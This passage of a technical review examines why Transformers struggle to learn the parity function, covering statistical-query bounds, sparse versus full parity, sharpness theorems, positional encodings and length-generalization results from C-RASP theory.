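| Pause-token study, 2025 | 2 layers | Strings of 20–300 bits | Final | 50 | About 50 at every length |
| Pause-token study, 2025, with a causal mask | 2 layers | The same | Running | 50 | Better on short strings, about 50 by 100 bits |
| *Sometimes less is more*, 2026, noisy sparse parity | GPT-style | 2,400 examples, d = 18 | Final | 50 | 53.7 on new examples |
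| *Sometimes less is more*, 2026, noisy sparse parity | GPT-style | 80,000 examples, d = 18 | Final | 50 | 50.6 on the training examples |

The 0.0% score reported in 2020 is consistent with the high scores in later studies, because the models of Butoi and colleagues also stayed close to chance on strings longer than any in training. At trained lengths, the small models in both studies learned a good deal when they had running labels. Some Transformers do learn parity, as Hahn and Rofin's did at 25 bits from a quarter of the possible strings.

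The studies that used only final answers disagree. They all count one answer per string, and guessing scores about 50% in each, so neither the scoring rule nor the chance level explains the disagreement. The contrast is sharpest at 20 bits, where the two-layer models in the pause-token study stayed at 50%, with or without a causal mask, while Hahn and Rofin obtained two-layer models that computed parity.

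The gap could come from the width, the number of different strings, the length of training or some combination. The existing results show that running labels and the amount of data can both change the outcome, but they don't test the effect of width. A direct test would repeat Hahn and Rofin's training at 20 and 25 bits with vectors of 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers, change nothing else, and report every run, including failures.

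## Why does gradient training struggle to find parity?

Gradient training struggles with parity for two separate reasons. In k-sparse parity, only k of the bits count, and the gradient carries almost no information about which ones. This search problem affects every kind of network. Full parity involves no search because every bit counts, but a Transformer that computes it on long strings can stop computing it correctly after a small change to its weights, and training has trouble reaching such fragile weights. The proofs about the search problem are older and apply to more kinds of network, but they don't explain failures on full parity.

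### Searching for the bits that count

Suppose 4 bits out of 40 determine the answer. The learner has to find the right set of four among 91,390 possible sets from labeled random strings.

If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose the right set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the learner guesses {1, 2, 3, 5}. The guess agrees with the label whenever x₄ = x₅, which is half the time. A guess with no correct bits also agrees half the time, so getting three of the four bits right does not improve accuracy.

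The gradient has the same problem. Let f be the network's output and y the label. For the squared error (y − f)², the derivative with respect to a weight w, averaged over random strings, is

2 · average of f · ∂f/∂w − 2 · average of y · ∂f/∂w.

Only the last term depends on the label. It is the correlation between the hidden parity and ∂f/∂w, which is a function of the string. No function can correlate well with many parities at once, because if its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all 2^n parities on n bits add up to exactly 1. A 40-bit string has 91,390 parities of four bits, so the typical correlation with one of them is at most about 0.003. There are about 138 billion parities of 20 bits, so the typical correlation is at most about 0.000003.

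A gradient computed from a batch of B strings has random error of about 1/√B, so detecting a signal of 0.000003 takes more than 100 billion strings. With fewer, the gradient looks nearly the same whichever 20 bits determine the parity. This argument applies to any architecture, since changing the architecture only replaces ∂f/∂w with another function of the string.

The general version of the argument concerns statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A statistical-query learner can ask only for the average of some function of the string and its label, never for individual examples, and each answer has a limited error. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, with a constant error, such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries to find a hidden set of k bits. They credit Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) and Abbe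 and Sandon (2020) with similar arguments for gradient training.

The data contain enough information to find the set. Each labeled string rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so around 17 strings would usually narrow 91,390 sets down to one or a few. The set can also be computed quickly by solving linear equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if it doesn't. The string 1011 with label 1 then gives the equation s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 modulo 2, and slightly more than 40 such equations determine all 40 unknowns by ordinary elimination. Elimination has to combine individual examples exactly, which is impossible with only an average of limited precision. It also fails if a few labels are wrong, and researchers believe that with noise every method needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k.

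### Long plateaus and sudden learning

Networks do still learn small sparse parities, nearly as fast as the statistical-query bound allows. Barak and colleagues trained feed-forward networks, single neurons with unusual activation functions, a simplified Transformer and several other designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with the parity depending on only 2, 3 or 4 of them. For every combination of design, string length and number of relevant bits, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The Transformer was among the less robust designs and needed batches of at least 16 strings.

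In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. From the outside this looks like a blind search that finally gets lucky, but Barak and colleagues found several signs that it isn't:

- In a blind search some runs would succeed almost immediately. Over a million runs, none did.
- Runs that started from the same weights but saw different random strings finished at similar times.
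- Very wide networks did not finish proportionally sooner, although a wide network would amount to many searches in parallel.

One explanation starts from the gradient at the first step. Take strings of five bits, each 1 or −1, and label each string with the product of bits 1 and 2. Consider a single neuron whose weights all equal 1 and which switches on when the sum of its inputs is positive. The gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of x₁ · x₂ · xᵢ over the strings that switch the neuron on. For i = 1, the two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving the average of x₂. For i = 3, nothing cancels, so the average is over a product of three bits. Whether most bits are positive correlates more strongly with a single bit than with a product of three, so the first step already distinguishes the two relevant weights, whose gradients have magnitude 0.19, from the three irrelevant ones, whose gradients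 have magnitude 0.06.

The gap between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks as the problem grows. With 41 bits, four of which count, the gradients are about 0.0016 for relevant weights and 0.0001 for the others. A batch of 190,000 strings has a random error of about 0.0016, so it would barely reveal the signal. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn this way from suitable starting weights, given batches on the order of n^k strings. Their experiments also worked with much smaller batches, which the proof doesn't cover.

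An idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of the input, shows why the error stays flat. With exact gradients, only the k relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3 and a start at 1, the growth rate is w², so w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The network answers well only once each relevant weight outweighs the other weights in its block. If each block has 10,000 bits, that means reaching about 100:

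| Time t | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100% |

By t = 0.9 the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the accuracy has barely changed. Barak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary networks, where the largest change in any weight from its initial value rose steadily during the plateau. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that a run has failed, especially if the experimenter stops it after a few passes without improvement.

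### Four bits out of forty, and all forty

Sparse and full parity are hard for different networks. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained Transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 random 40-bit strings and tested them on 10,000 others. They tuned both extensively and took the best accuracy on each of five data sets:

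| Task on 40 bits | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 hidden bits | Learned it and did well on new strings | 100% on training strings, close to 50% on new ones |
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled even to fit the training strings | Learned it easily |

On strings of up to 20 bits, both kinds of network learned both tasks, so the contrast appears only as the strings get longer.

An LSTM can solve full parity by flipping one stored bit at each 1. In the sparse version it must also find the four positions that matter, but it memorized the training set instead. A Transformer can attend to only the four relevant positions, which leaves a parity of four bits to compute. The Transformers learned the function from as few as 2,500 strings, and reached perfect accuracy on new strings even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. With 1,000 strings they always overfitted.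 Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results on new strings when 5 of 100 bits were relevant, which allows 75 million possible sets of positions.

The Transformers that struggled with parity over all 40 bits had up to six layers and vectors of up to 128 numbers. The widest were as wide as Hahn and Rofin's models that learned parity at 25 and 30 bits, so width alone did not make 40 bits learnable from 30,000 strings.

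*Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why attention suits the sparse task. A feed-forward network that must be able to learn the parity of any k bits needs at least on the order of n parameters, because gradient descent changes the values of connections but never adds new ones. If the network has no connection to bit 17, flipping that bit can't change its output, so the network will be at chance on every parity that includes it.

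A Transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it doesn't need a separate parameter for each bit. Han and Ghoshdastidar represent position i in an n-bit string as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πi/n. Each attention head has its own direction on the circle and attends mostly to the position nearest that direction. Training only has to rotate k heads until they point at the k relevant positions. Their network has 18k + 2 parameters, or 74 when k = 4, regardless of n. They also prove that if the heads stay fixed while the rest of the network trains, the network does no better than chance on some sets of relevant bits unless the number of heads or the size of the weights grows with n.

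This result concerns the number of parameters and doesn't make the search any faster. Han and Ghoshdastidar set the feed-forward part by hand to compute the parity of k bits and freeze it, so training only has to find the positions of those bits. They compute exact gradients over all 2^n strings, which puts their learner outside the limited precision that the statistical-query bound assumes. The guaranteed rate of progress per step shrinks like 1/2^n. For 40-bit strings, 1/2^n is less than a trillionth, so the theorem is compatible with impractically long training times. The attention is also nearly hard, because its scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with n.

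### Why the search argument does not cover full parity

Full parity has only one possible set of relevant bits, so the learner doesn't have to search for them. The argument about correlations averages over many candidate parities, so it doesn't rule out a large correlation with one particular parity. A learner could even start with weights that already compute full parity.

*Learning High-Degree Parities*, a 2024 paper on feed-forward networks, states that gradient training with large batches and limited precision fails from every starting point when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow without limit. The proof needs a large class of parities, so it does not cover the "almost-full" parities that the paper also studies, which leave out only a fixed number of bits however long the string is. For example, if at most one of 40 bits is irrelevant, there are only 41 candidate parities.

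Whether gradient training can learn high-degree parities depends on the starting weights. If every weight in the first layer starts at +1 or −1 at random, a two-layer network can perfectly learn parities over almost all the input bits. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution instead, gradient descent with limited precision can't learn high-degree parities, at least with the loss function the proof assumes.

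Some arithmetic makes the difference plausible. With weights and bits all equal to +1 or −1, the input to a neuron is n minus twice the number of places where weight and bit disagree. Flipping any bit changes that count by one, so the neuron's input determines the parity of the string. A neuron that only checks whether more than half the places agree will match the parity, or its opposite, on 56% of random 41-bit strings, a far larger signal than the millionths in the search problem. With Gaussian weights, almost every string produces a different value, and odd- and even-parity strings are mixed throughout the range.

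The theorem is about feed-forward networks and doesn't apply directly to Transformers. But a Transformer with roughly uniform attention gives every 1 the same token vector and about the same weight, which resembles equal weights more than Gaussian ones, although positional encodings make the resemblance less exact. If anything, this suggests that a Transformer should get a usable signal about full parity, so its trouble must have another cause.

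### Parity needs extreme settings

Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to parity's high average sensitivity, since flipping any bit of the string changes its parity. In a Transformer with soft attention, flipping one bit changes each average by only about 1/n, so the network has to magnify that small change. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalization, which multiplies a nearly constant vector by a large factor. Hahn and Rofin define the blowup as the largest such factor in each layer, multiplied over all layers.

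Their Corollary 5 puts a lower limit on the two combined:

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n.

H is the number of attention heads, and C is a number that grows with the size of the weights and doesn't depend on n. Leaving out the small last term and using natural logarithms, the right-hand side is:

| String length | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
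| 100 | 4.7 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 269 | 0.21 | 0.0003 |

This bound does not rule out a single network that computes majority, or "the first bit is 1", at all lengths. For parity, the requirement keeps growing with length, so either the weights or the blowup must grow too.

The inequality rules out very little at the lengths people test, because C contains a factor that is exponential in the attention weights above the first layer. In a two-layer network with 128 numbers per vector, this factor is about 167 when the relevant matrix product has a norm of only 0.01, so a requirement of 4.7 is easily met.

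In experiments, the trade-off appears at much shorter lengths than those where the inequality would make it unavoidable. Hahn and Rofin trained models with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. At every length, models with smaller weights had a larger blowup. Parity looked like the other functions at 5 bits, but at 10, 15 and 20 bits parity models needed larger weights than the others for the same blowup, and the gap widened with length.

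### Small changes destroy the function

A network that depends on extreme magnification is fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights are shifted by a small random amount. The correct outputs are +1 and −1, so a sharpness of 1 is as bad as replacing the network with one that always outputs 0.

Their Theorem 6 gives a lower limit on sharpness for long strings. If the network outputs exactly +1 or −1, the limit is the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that becomes negligible for wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1, so on long enough strings even a tiny random shift destroys the function. For majority, the first bit and any other function whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem gives no lower limit.

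The proof works roughly as follows:

1. To magnify a very small difference, layer normalization needs a vector whose entries are almost equal. Otherwise the variance is too large and the multiplier stays modest.
2. A random shift in the weights just before the normalization moves this vector in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, the shifted vector almost never lands near a constant one, so the large multiplier disappears.
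3. Without the multiplier, the network's average sensitivity must grow more slowly than n.
4. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must disagree on a large share of strings, so the shifted network no longer computes parity.

In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network, the score entering the last normalization is only about 0.0000015 at a thousand positions. A random shift of 0.001 there would swamp the score, and the network would give the same answer to every string. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that their solution was fragile in one particular weight. Theorem 6 extends this fragility to every sufficiently wide Transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, whatever method it uses.

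"Sufficiently wide" means that the vectors have more than 12 numbers for each layer in the model. The two-layer models with 128 numbers meet this condition, but Chiang and Cholak's two-layer models with 16 numbers and Butoi and colleagues' five-layer models with 32 do not. So the theorem does not strictly apply to some of the best-known failures. The order of the limits also matters, because any given shift does damage at some string length, but at any given length a small enough shift is harmless.

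Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness in models that had successfully learned each function at lengths from 4 to 30. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight. Besides parity, majority and the first bit, they tested the mean, which returns the average of the bits as a number between −1 and 1:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation between length and sharpness |
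|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | On the order of √n | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 1/n | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and the trend for the mean was indistinguishable from zero. By about 30 bits, the parity models had nearly reached a sharpness of 1, the value the theorem gives for very long strings.

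This is strong evidence that trained parity models are unusually fragile, but the noise in the test was not tiny. Over the roughly 131,000 attention weights alone, noise of 0.02 per weight gives a total displacement of about 7. The theorem concerns shifts that shrink toward zero, so the experiment supports its prediction about which functions are fragile more than it confirms the limit.

### What happens during training

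Hahn and Rofin tracked loss and sharpness in the training runs that learned parity at 25 bits. When the loss suddenly dropped, sharpness jumped and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially, as the trade-off predicts. Sharpness fell somewhat, but after 100,000 steps it was still far above the level that models of less sensitive functions reach quickly.

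The timing fits the idea that training has to enter a narrow, steep-sided valley in the loss, but it doesn't show how the models found the valley. The sparse-parity networks also had a plateau followed by a sudden drop, in their case because a weak signal built up slowly. Nobody in these studies checked for similar hidden progress in Transformers on full parity, so a weak signal and a narrow valley could both contribute.

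Another of their experiments tested which functions Transformers tend to learn when several fit the training data. They generated random functions of 10 bits, trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had the trained models label all the strings. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the smaller the training set, the lower the sensitivity. New models trained on the complete tables of these functions were also less sharp than models trained on the original tables. This bias toward low sensitivity works against parity, which has the highest possible sensitivity, whenever the training strings don't determine the function.

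### How rarely random weights compute parity

If parity settings are so fragile, they should also be rare. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, made this precise by asking what a Transformer computes when its weights are random. They count the strings with zero sensitivity, where no single flip changes the answer, instead of using average sensitivity. The string of all 1s is an example for majority. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes the answer.

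Suppose a Transformer has bounded weights and encodings, and its layer normalization uses ε above zero, as in all standard software. If its answer must clear a fixed margin, it eventually fails on any non-constant function as inputs grow longer. This result strengthens Hahn's earlier point about vanishing confidence.

With ε = 0 the magnification has no upper limit, but the outcome for random weights hardly improves. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a random Transformer has at least

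N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width and L the number of layers. Since parity has none, a random network almost surely fails to compute it on long enough strings. Majority escapes because the number of its sensitivity-zero strings grows exponentially.

The same theorem also rules out "the first bit is 1", because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Yet Transformers learn that function easily. In the paper's experiments on 100-bit strings, all the models trained on the first bit or majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities. Kövér and colleagues call functions like the first bit "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their proof is about weights drawn at random, not weights found by training.

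"Long enough" can also be very long. For a network with two layers and 128 numbers per vector, the formula requires N^26.75 strings. At 100 bits that is more than 10^53, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist. The guarantee can't take effect before 206 bits, the first length with more possible strings than the formula requires, and it may start much later. The theorem therefore has no bearing on Hahn and Rofin's successes at 30 bits or less.

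Exact constructions don't contradict the theorem either. A random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half, but one half still exists. Chiang and Cholak's fragile weight is similar. At any given length, training could land in the small range of values around 1 that gives the right answers, but only a weight of exactly 1 works at every length. The theorems don't apply to the four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because its positional encodings grow without limit and both sets of proofs assume that they stay bounded.

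Hahn and Rofin state that their theorems describe the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it. The theorems also apply only to Transformers without a causal mask, and they leave open whether masked models face the same limits. Training may have trouble finding a steep valley in the loss, but most of their parity runs probably found one.

Random starting weights can't be the whole explanation either. In the 2022 study, Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of untrained networks. Transformers computed much less sensitive functions than LSTMs when weights were drawn uniformly from a wide range, but only somewhat less sensitive ones with the usual starting weights. Both kinds of network had low sensitivity with the usual weights, yet the LSTMs still learned parity on all 40 bits.

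## Why does success at one length not carry over to longer strings?

A Transformer can compute parity correctly on every string of up to 40 bits using a rule that fails at 60, so its accuracy on the shorter strings does not show whether it has learned a rule that works at every length. Untrained position vectors and diluted attention explain poor length generalization on other tasks, and both problems can be fixed there. Fixing the position vectors does not help with parity, and theory suggests that fixing diluted attention is unlikely to help either. The more basic problem seems to be that the rules Transformers can reliably learn work by comparing counts, and no fixed set of comparisons separates odd from even at every length.

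### Trained on 40 bits, tested on 500

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 15 tasks, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each run used a million batches of 128 new strings, which they found was enough for near-optimal training performance on every task. The Transformers had five layers, vectors of 64 numbers and no causal mask. For parity, the networks gave one answer per string, so guessing scores 50%.

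On the longer strings, recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100% on parity. The best Transformer score over ten random starts, three learning rates and five choices of positional information, including none, was 52.0%. The average over random starts was 50.4%.

A score of 52.0% is slightly better than guessing. A model could get this average by answering perfectly up to 58 bits and guessing on longer strings, or by having a tiny advantage at every length.

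Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, repeated the Transformer experiments with the same lengths and twice as many training steps. Three of the tasks ignore the order of the input. Besides parity, there is Cycle Navigation, where the model follows steps of +1, −1 or 0 around a circle of five places and names the final place, and Bucket Sort, where it sorts a string of digits from 0 to 4. These are the best scores on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, in percent:

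| Task | Chance | No positional encoding | Best of five standard encodings | Best of five randomized encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 73.6 |
| Bucket Sort | 20 | 23.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 |

Both studies therefore tried removing positional encodings. This made no difference on parity. On Cycle Navigation it worked better than any standard encoding, although the average accuracy over random starts was only 33.9%.

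Leaving out positional information was the worst choice on Bucket Sort, where the output has to be in order even though the order of the input doesn't matter. The model writes its answer at identical blank tokens after the string, so without positional information it has to write the same digit at all of them. Always writing the most common digit would score about 23.6% at these lengths, so the model's 23.7% is probably as good as this design can do.

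### Untrained position vectors

Delétang and colleagues suspect that Transformers fail on longer strings because the positional encodings take unfamiliar values beyond the training lengths. They found that, in a Transformer trained to reverse strings, the first-layer activations were similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

Ruoss and colleagues designed a way to expose a model to large position numbers while training it on short strings. At each training step, they draw a random position between 1 and 2,048 for each symbol and assign the positions in increasing order. A four-bit string might get the positions 17, 803, 1,100 and 1,950 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

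Randomized position encodings worked well on several tasks. With encodings based on the distance between symbols, randomization raised the score on string reversal from 58.3% to 95.1%. With learned position vectors, it raised the score on Bucket Sort from 25.9% to 99.5%. But on parity, the best randomized encoding scored only 52.6%, less than one point above a model with no position encoding.

Untrained position vectors are therefore not the main obstacle for parity. The models without positional encodings support this conclusion, since they had no position vectors to leave untrained. Ruoss and colleagues present their method as a fix for one of several causes of failure.

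Randomizing position numbers may even block a solution. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s and reads a label there. If a 40-bit string receives 40 of 2,048 possible position numbers at random, the number equal to its count of 1s is missing about 98% of the time.

In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw positions from a continuous range instead of a list of whole numbers. They report better results on length-generalization tasks and on commonsense reasoning, but these positions are no better suited to finding position k than whole numbers are.

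### Diluted attention

Transformers also generalize badly on FIRST, Chiang and Cholak's task of deciding whether a string's first bit is 1, even though the answer depends on a single bit. They trained Transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. None of the four training lengths gave perfect accuracy.

Their explanation is that attention becomes diluted. Suppose a one-layer model gives the first bit e^c times the weight of every other position, including the start token. The model answers 1 if the 1s in the string receive more than half of the total weight, and the start token always counts toward 0.

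In a string of ten bits, the first bit needs just over nine times the weight of each other bit to determine the output even when all the others disagree. That weight is too small at length 1,000, where the numbers of 1s and 0s among the other bits typically differ by about 32, so the model is right only about 60% of the time. Consistent with this, models trained at length 10 hardly beat guessing on the long test strings. Chiang and Cholak also found that the shorter the training strings, the weaker the attention on the first bit of those test strings.

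Multiplying all attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, fixes this. The first bit then has e^(c·log n) = n^c votes. With c = 1, it has n votes and all the other positions together have n − 1, so it has a majority at every length. With this change, models trained at each of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000.

The scaling also helped a little with real text. Chiang and Cholak trained a model to translate English into Vietnamese on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested it on longer ones. With the scaling, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, the scaling had no significant effect.

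In parity, no single position should get most of the attention. The first layer of the hand-built network gives every position an attention score of zero, so multiplying the scores by log n has no effect. The scaling helps the second layer little, because the final score still cannot exceed 2/n² in size.

Hahn and Rofin predict more generally that scaling the first layer's attention scores with log n won't help, because their Theorem 6, on the sharpness of parity solutions, still holds under that scaling. The theorem doesn't cover the full repair, because it requires the attention weights in later layers to stay bounded, whereas Chiang and Cholak scale every layer. Chiang and Cholak report results for the scaled model on FIRST and on translation, but not on parity, so their work doesn't test the prediction.

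### Memorized counts and near misses

A model could also fit the training strings by memorizing the right answer for each count of 1s from 0 to 40. It would then be correct on longer strings until the number of 1s passed 40, which happens at around 80 bits in random strings. It would score about 54.5% on the 41-to-500-bit test.

The best Transformers scored between 51.8% and 52.6%. This suggests that they fail even on counts they saw in training, perhaps because they miscount on strings slightly longer than the training strings. Memorizing counts is therefore at most part of the explanation. The training strings don't force a model to memorize an answer for each count, since LSTMs trained on strings of the same lengths learned the real rule.

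Cycle Navigation fits this explanation better. Its answer depends on the number of +1 steps minus the number of −1 steps, which stays small in random strings. After 200 steps, the difference is between −10 and 10 in nearly two thirds of cases, and training strings of 40 steps already cover that range. A lookup table from differences to answers would therefore work on many longer strings, and the Transformers scored far above chance.

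A model that has learned the right method can still fail on longer strings if one weight is slightly off. If the fragile weight in Chiang and Cholak's network is 1.01 instead of 1, the network makes no errors on strings of up to 40 bits but gives the wrong answer on every string with between fifty and a hundred and fifty 1s.

Hahn and Rofin use Theorem 6 to explain poor length generalization on parity. An exact solution may work at every length, but even the smallest deviation from it leads, on average, to failure on sufficiently long strings, and training practically never stops exactly on a solution.

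The five-layer models of Delétang and colleagues are just wide enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem explains why training on short strings won't produce a model that works at every length. It doesn't predict the length at which failure starts, so it can't explain why these models were already close to chance accuracy on most lengths above 40.

### Programs that work at every length

Another approach is to ask which tasks have a solution that stays the same at every length. RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations imitate the layers of a Transformer. Parity is easy to write in RASP, so RASP alone can't explain the failures. Zhou and colleagues later conjectured that Transformers generalize to longer strings exactly on the tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. They also suggested that parity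 may have no RASP-L program, though Hahn and Rofin point out that the expressive power of RASP-L is not well understood.

Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the conjecture for another variant, C-RASP (counting RASP). As Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Transformers trained with an idealized learning procedure are guaranteed to generalize to longer strings on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define.

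A C-RASP program is a fixed list of tests that run at every position of the string. It can

- check which symbol stands at the position,
- count the positions so far at which an earlier test came out true,
- multiply such counts by fixed whole numbers, add them up and compare the total with a constant,
- combine tests with "and", "or" and "not".

The result at the last position is the answer. Majority needs only one comparison, whether the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is above zero. The program for FIRST checks whether any position so far is the first position and holds a 1. For (ab)*, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, the program checks that the number of a's minus the number of b's has always been 0 or 1 and is now 0.

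Parity has no such program. To see this, run any C-RASP program on strings that consist only of 1s:

1. At position k, the number of 1s so far is k and the number of 0s is zero. A comparison such as 3k − 7 ≥ 0 pits a straight line against a constant, so beyond some k its answer never changes again.
2. If the program counts how often that test came out true, the count eventually either grows by one at every step or stops growing. It is again a straight line in k.
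3. The next comparison therefore also settles on one answer, and so does every later one.

A program has finitely many tests, so its answer stops changing beyond some length, whereas parity keeps alternating. This argument resembles the earlier one about polynomial inequalities in symbol counts.

Positional encodings enlarge the class but don't bring parity into it. Huang and colleagues showed that Transformers with absolute position vectors correspond to a version of C-RASP that can also test properties such as whether a position is even, which is enough for (aa)*. For parity, the strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on all end at even positions, so the new test gives the same result at the end of each, and the argument above applies with 01 in place of 1. If the program checks for longer periods, spacing the 1s further apart has the same effect.

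Hand-built Transformers for parity don't contradict this result. C-RASP corresponds to Transformers that use a fixed number of bits for every quantity outside attention, but Chiang and Cholak's network has to store k/n outside attention, which takes more precision as n grows.

The failures on FIRST don't contradict the theorem either. It guarantees success only once the training strings are long enough, without giving the required length.

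### Which languages generalize in practice

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that decides, for any finite-state machine, whether C-RASP can define its language. They checked the theory on 125 such languages. For each one, they trained GPT-2-style Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had a causal mask but no positional encodings, and they had to output the machine's state after every symbol.

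The models stayed near-perfect on languages inside C-RASP, but their accuracy on languages outside it usually collapsed soon after length 50. Ten times as much training data did not change the pattern, and neither did training on strings of up to 200 symbols, which Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried with 50 more complex languages. They chose each model's settings by its score on the longest test strings, so the successes are best cases and the failures are more convincing.

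Parity is not in C-RASP. When a finite automaton whose language is in C-RASP reads the same block of symbols over and over, it eventually ends every block in the same state. The parity automaton never does this on a run of 1s, because each 1 switches its state.

Li and Cotterell (2025) had concluded that Transformers consistently fail to generalize in length unless the language has a machine that never returns to a state it has left. This condition is narrower than C-RASP because it excludes (ab)*, whose machine alternates between expecting an a and expecting a b, while C-RASP includes it. Both accounts exclude parity.

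Yang, Veseli and colleagues suggest three reasons for the disagreement:

- **Lengths.** The two studies trained and tested on different ranges of lengths, so their results may not be comparable.
- **Task.** Li and Cotterell trained models to accept or reject whole strings, while the newer study asked for the state at every position.
- **Languages.** Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are inside C-RASP but outside their own boundary. Before the new algorithm, nobody had a general way to find more.

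They present these as likely but untested causes. The difference in task is a plausible cause, given how much labels at every position helped Butoi and colleagues' models on parity. If it is the main cause, the C-RASP boundary may describe Transformers trained with detailed labels better than those trained with one label per string.

### How long the training strings must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues asked how long the training strings must be for an ideal learner to generalize to all longer strings. The learner sees every string up to some length, with the correct answers, and knows an upper limit on the size of the C-RASP program that determines those answers. They proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length once programs may count the results of other counts, which corresponds to a Transformer with two layers.

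The proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. Otherwise, the learner can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything only by seeing a string that encodes a solution. A computable limit on the length of that string would therefore let us decide whether a given equation has a solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

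A weaker version of C-RASP, which matches Transformers whose attention also has fixed precision, does have a computable limit on the training length needed to generalize to longer strings. That length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also bounds the number of training strings for these fixed-precision models. Without positional encodings, such a model behaves like a machine that never returns to a state it has left. It might wait for an a, then for a b, then for another a. Training strings that end before the machine has gone through all its states can't reveal the whole rule.

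Suppose the machine has a chain of 15 steps, and each random bit has a 50% chance of moving it forward one step. A 15-bit string has a 1 in 32,768 chance of completing the chain, while a 30-bit string completes it more than half the time and a 45-bit string about 99% of the time. This is why Henry and colleagues find that making the strings longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

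None of these bounds gives the length of training strings needed for parity. They all require the target to have a program or a forward-only machine of the right kind, and parity has neither, since its machine returns to the "even" state after every second 1.

For any fixed training length, however, C-RASP does have a program that computes parity correctly, because the program can test for each odd count separately. For strings of up to 40 bits, twenty comparisons are enough, and the program first fails on a string of forty-one 1s. For training strings of up to 80 bits, it would need forty comparisons and would first fail on a string of eighty-one 1s.

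## Do other symmetric functions cause the same trouble?

Transformers have much the same trouble with other symmetric functions as with parity when the answer keeps changing as the number of 1s grows, as it does for divisibility by 3. Majority changes its answer only once, and Transformers learn it easily. They still do far better than guessing at majority on strings ten times longer than those in training.

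### How often the answer changes

As the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, the output of a constant function never changes, and the output of parity changes n times. A threshold function, such as majority or "at least five 1s", changes output once. Divisibility by m changes output about twice in every m steps, once when the count reaches a multiple of m and once when it moves past it.

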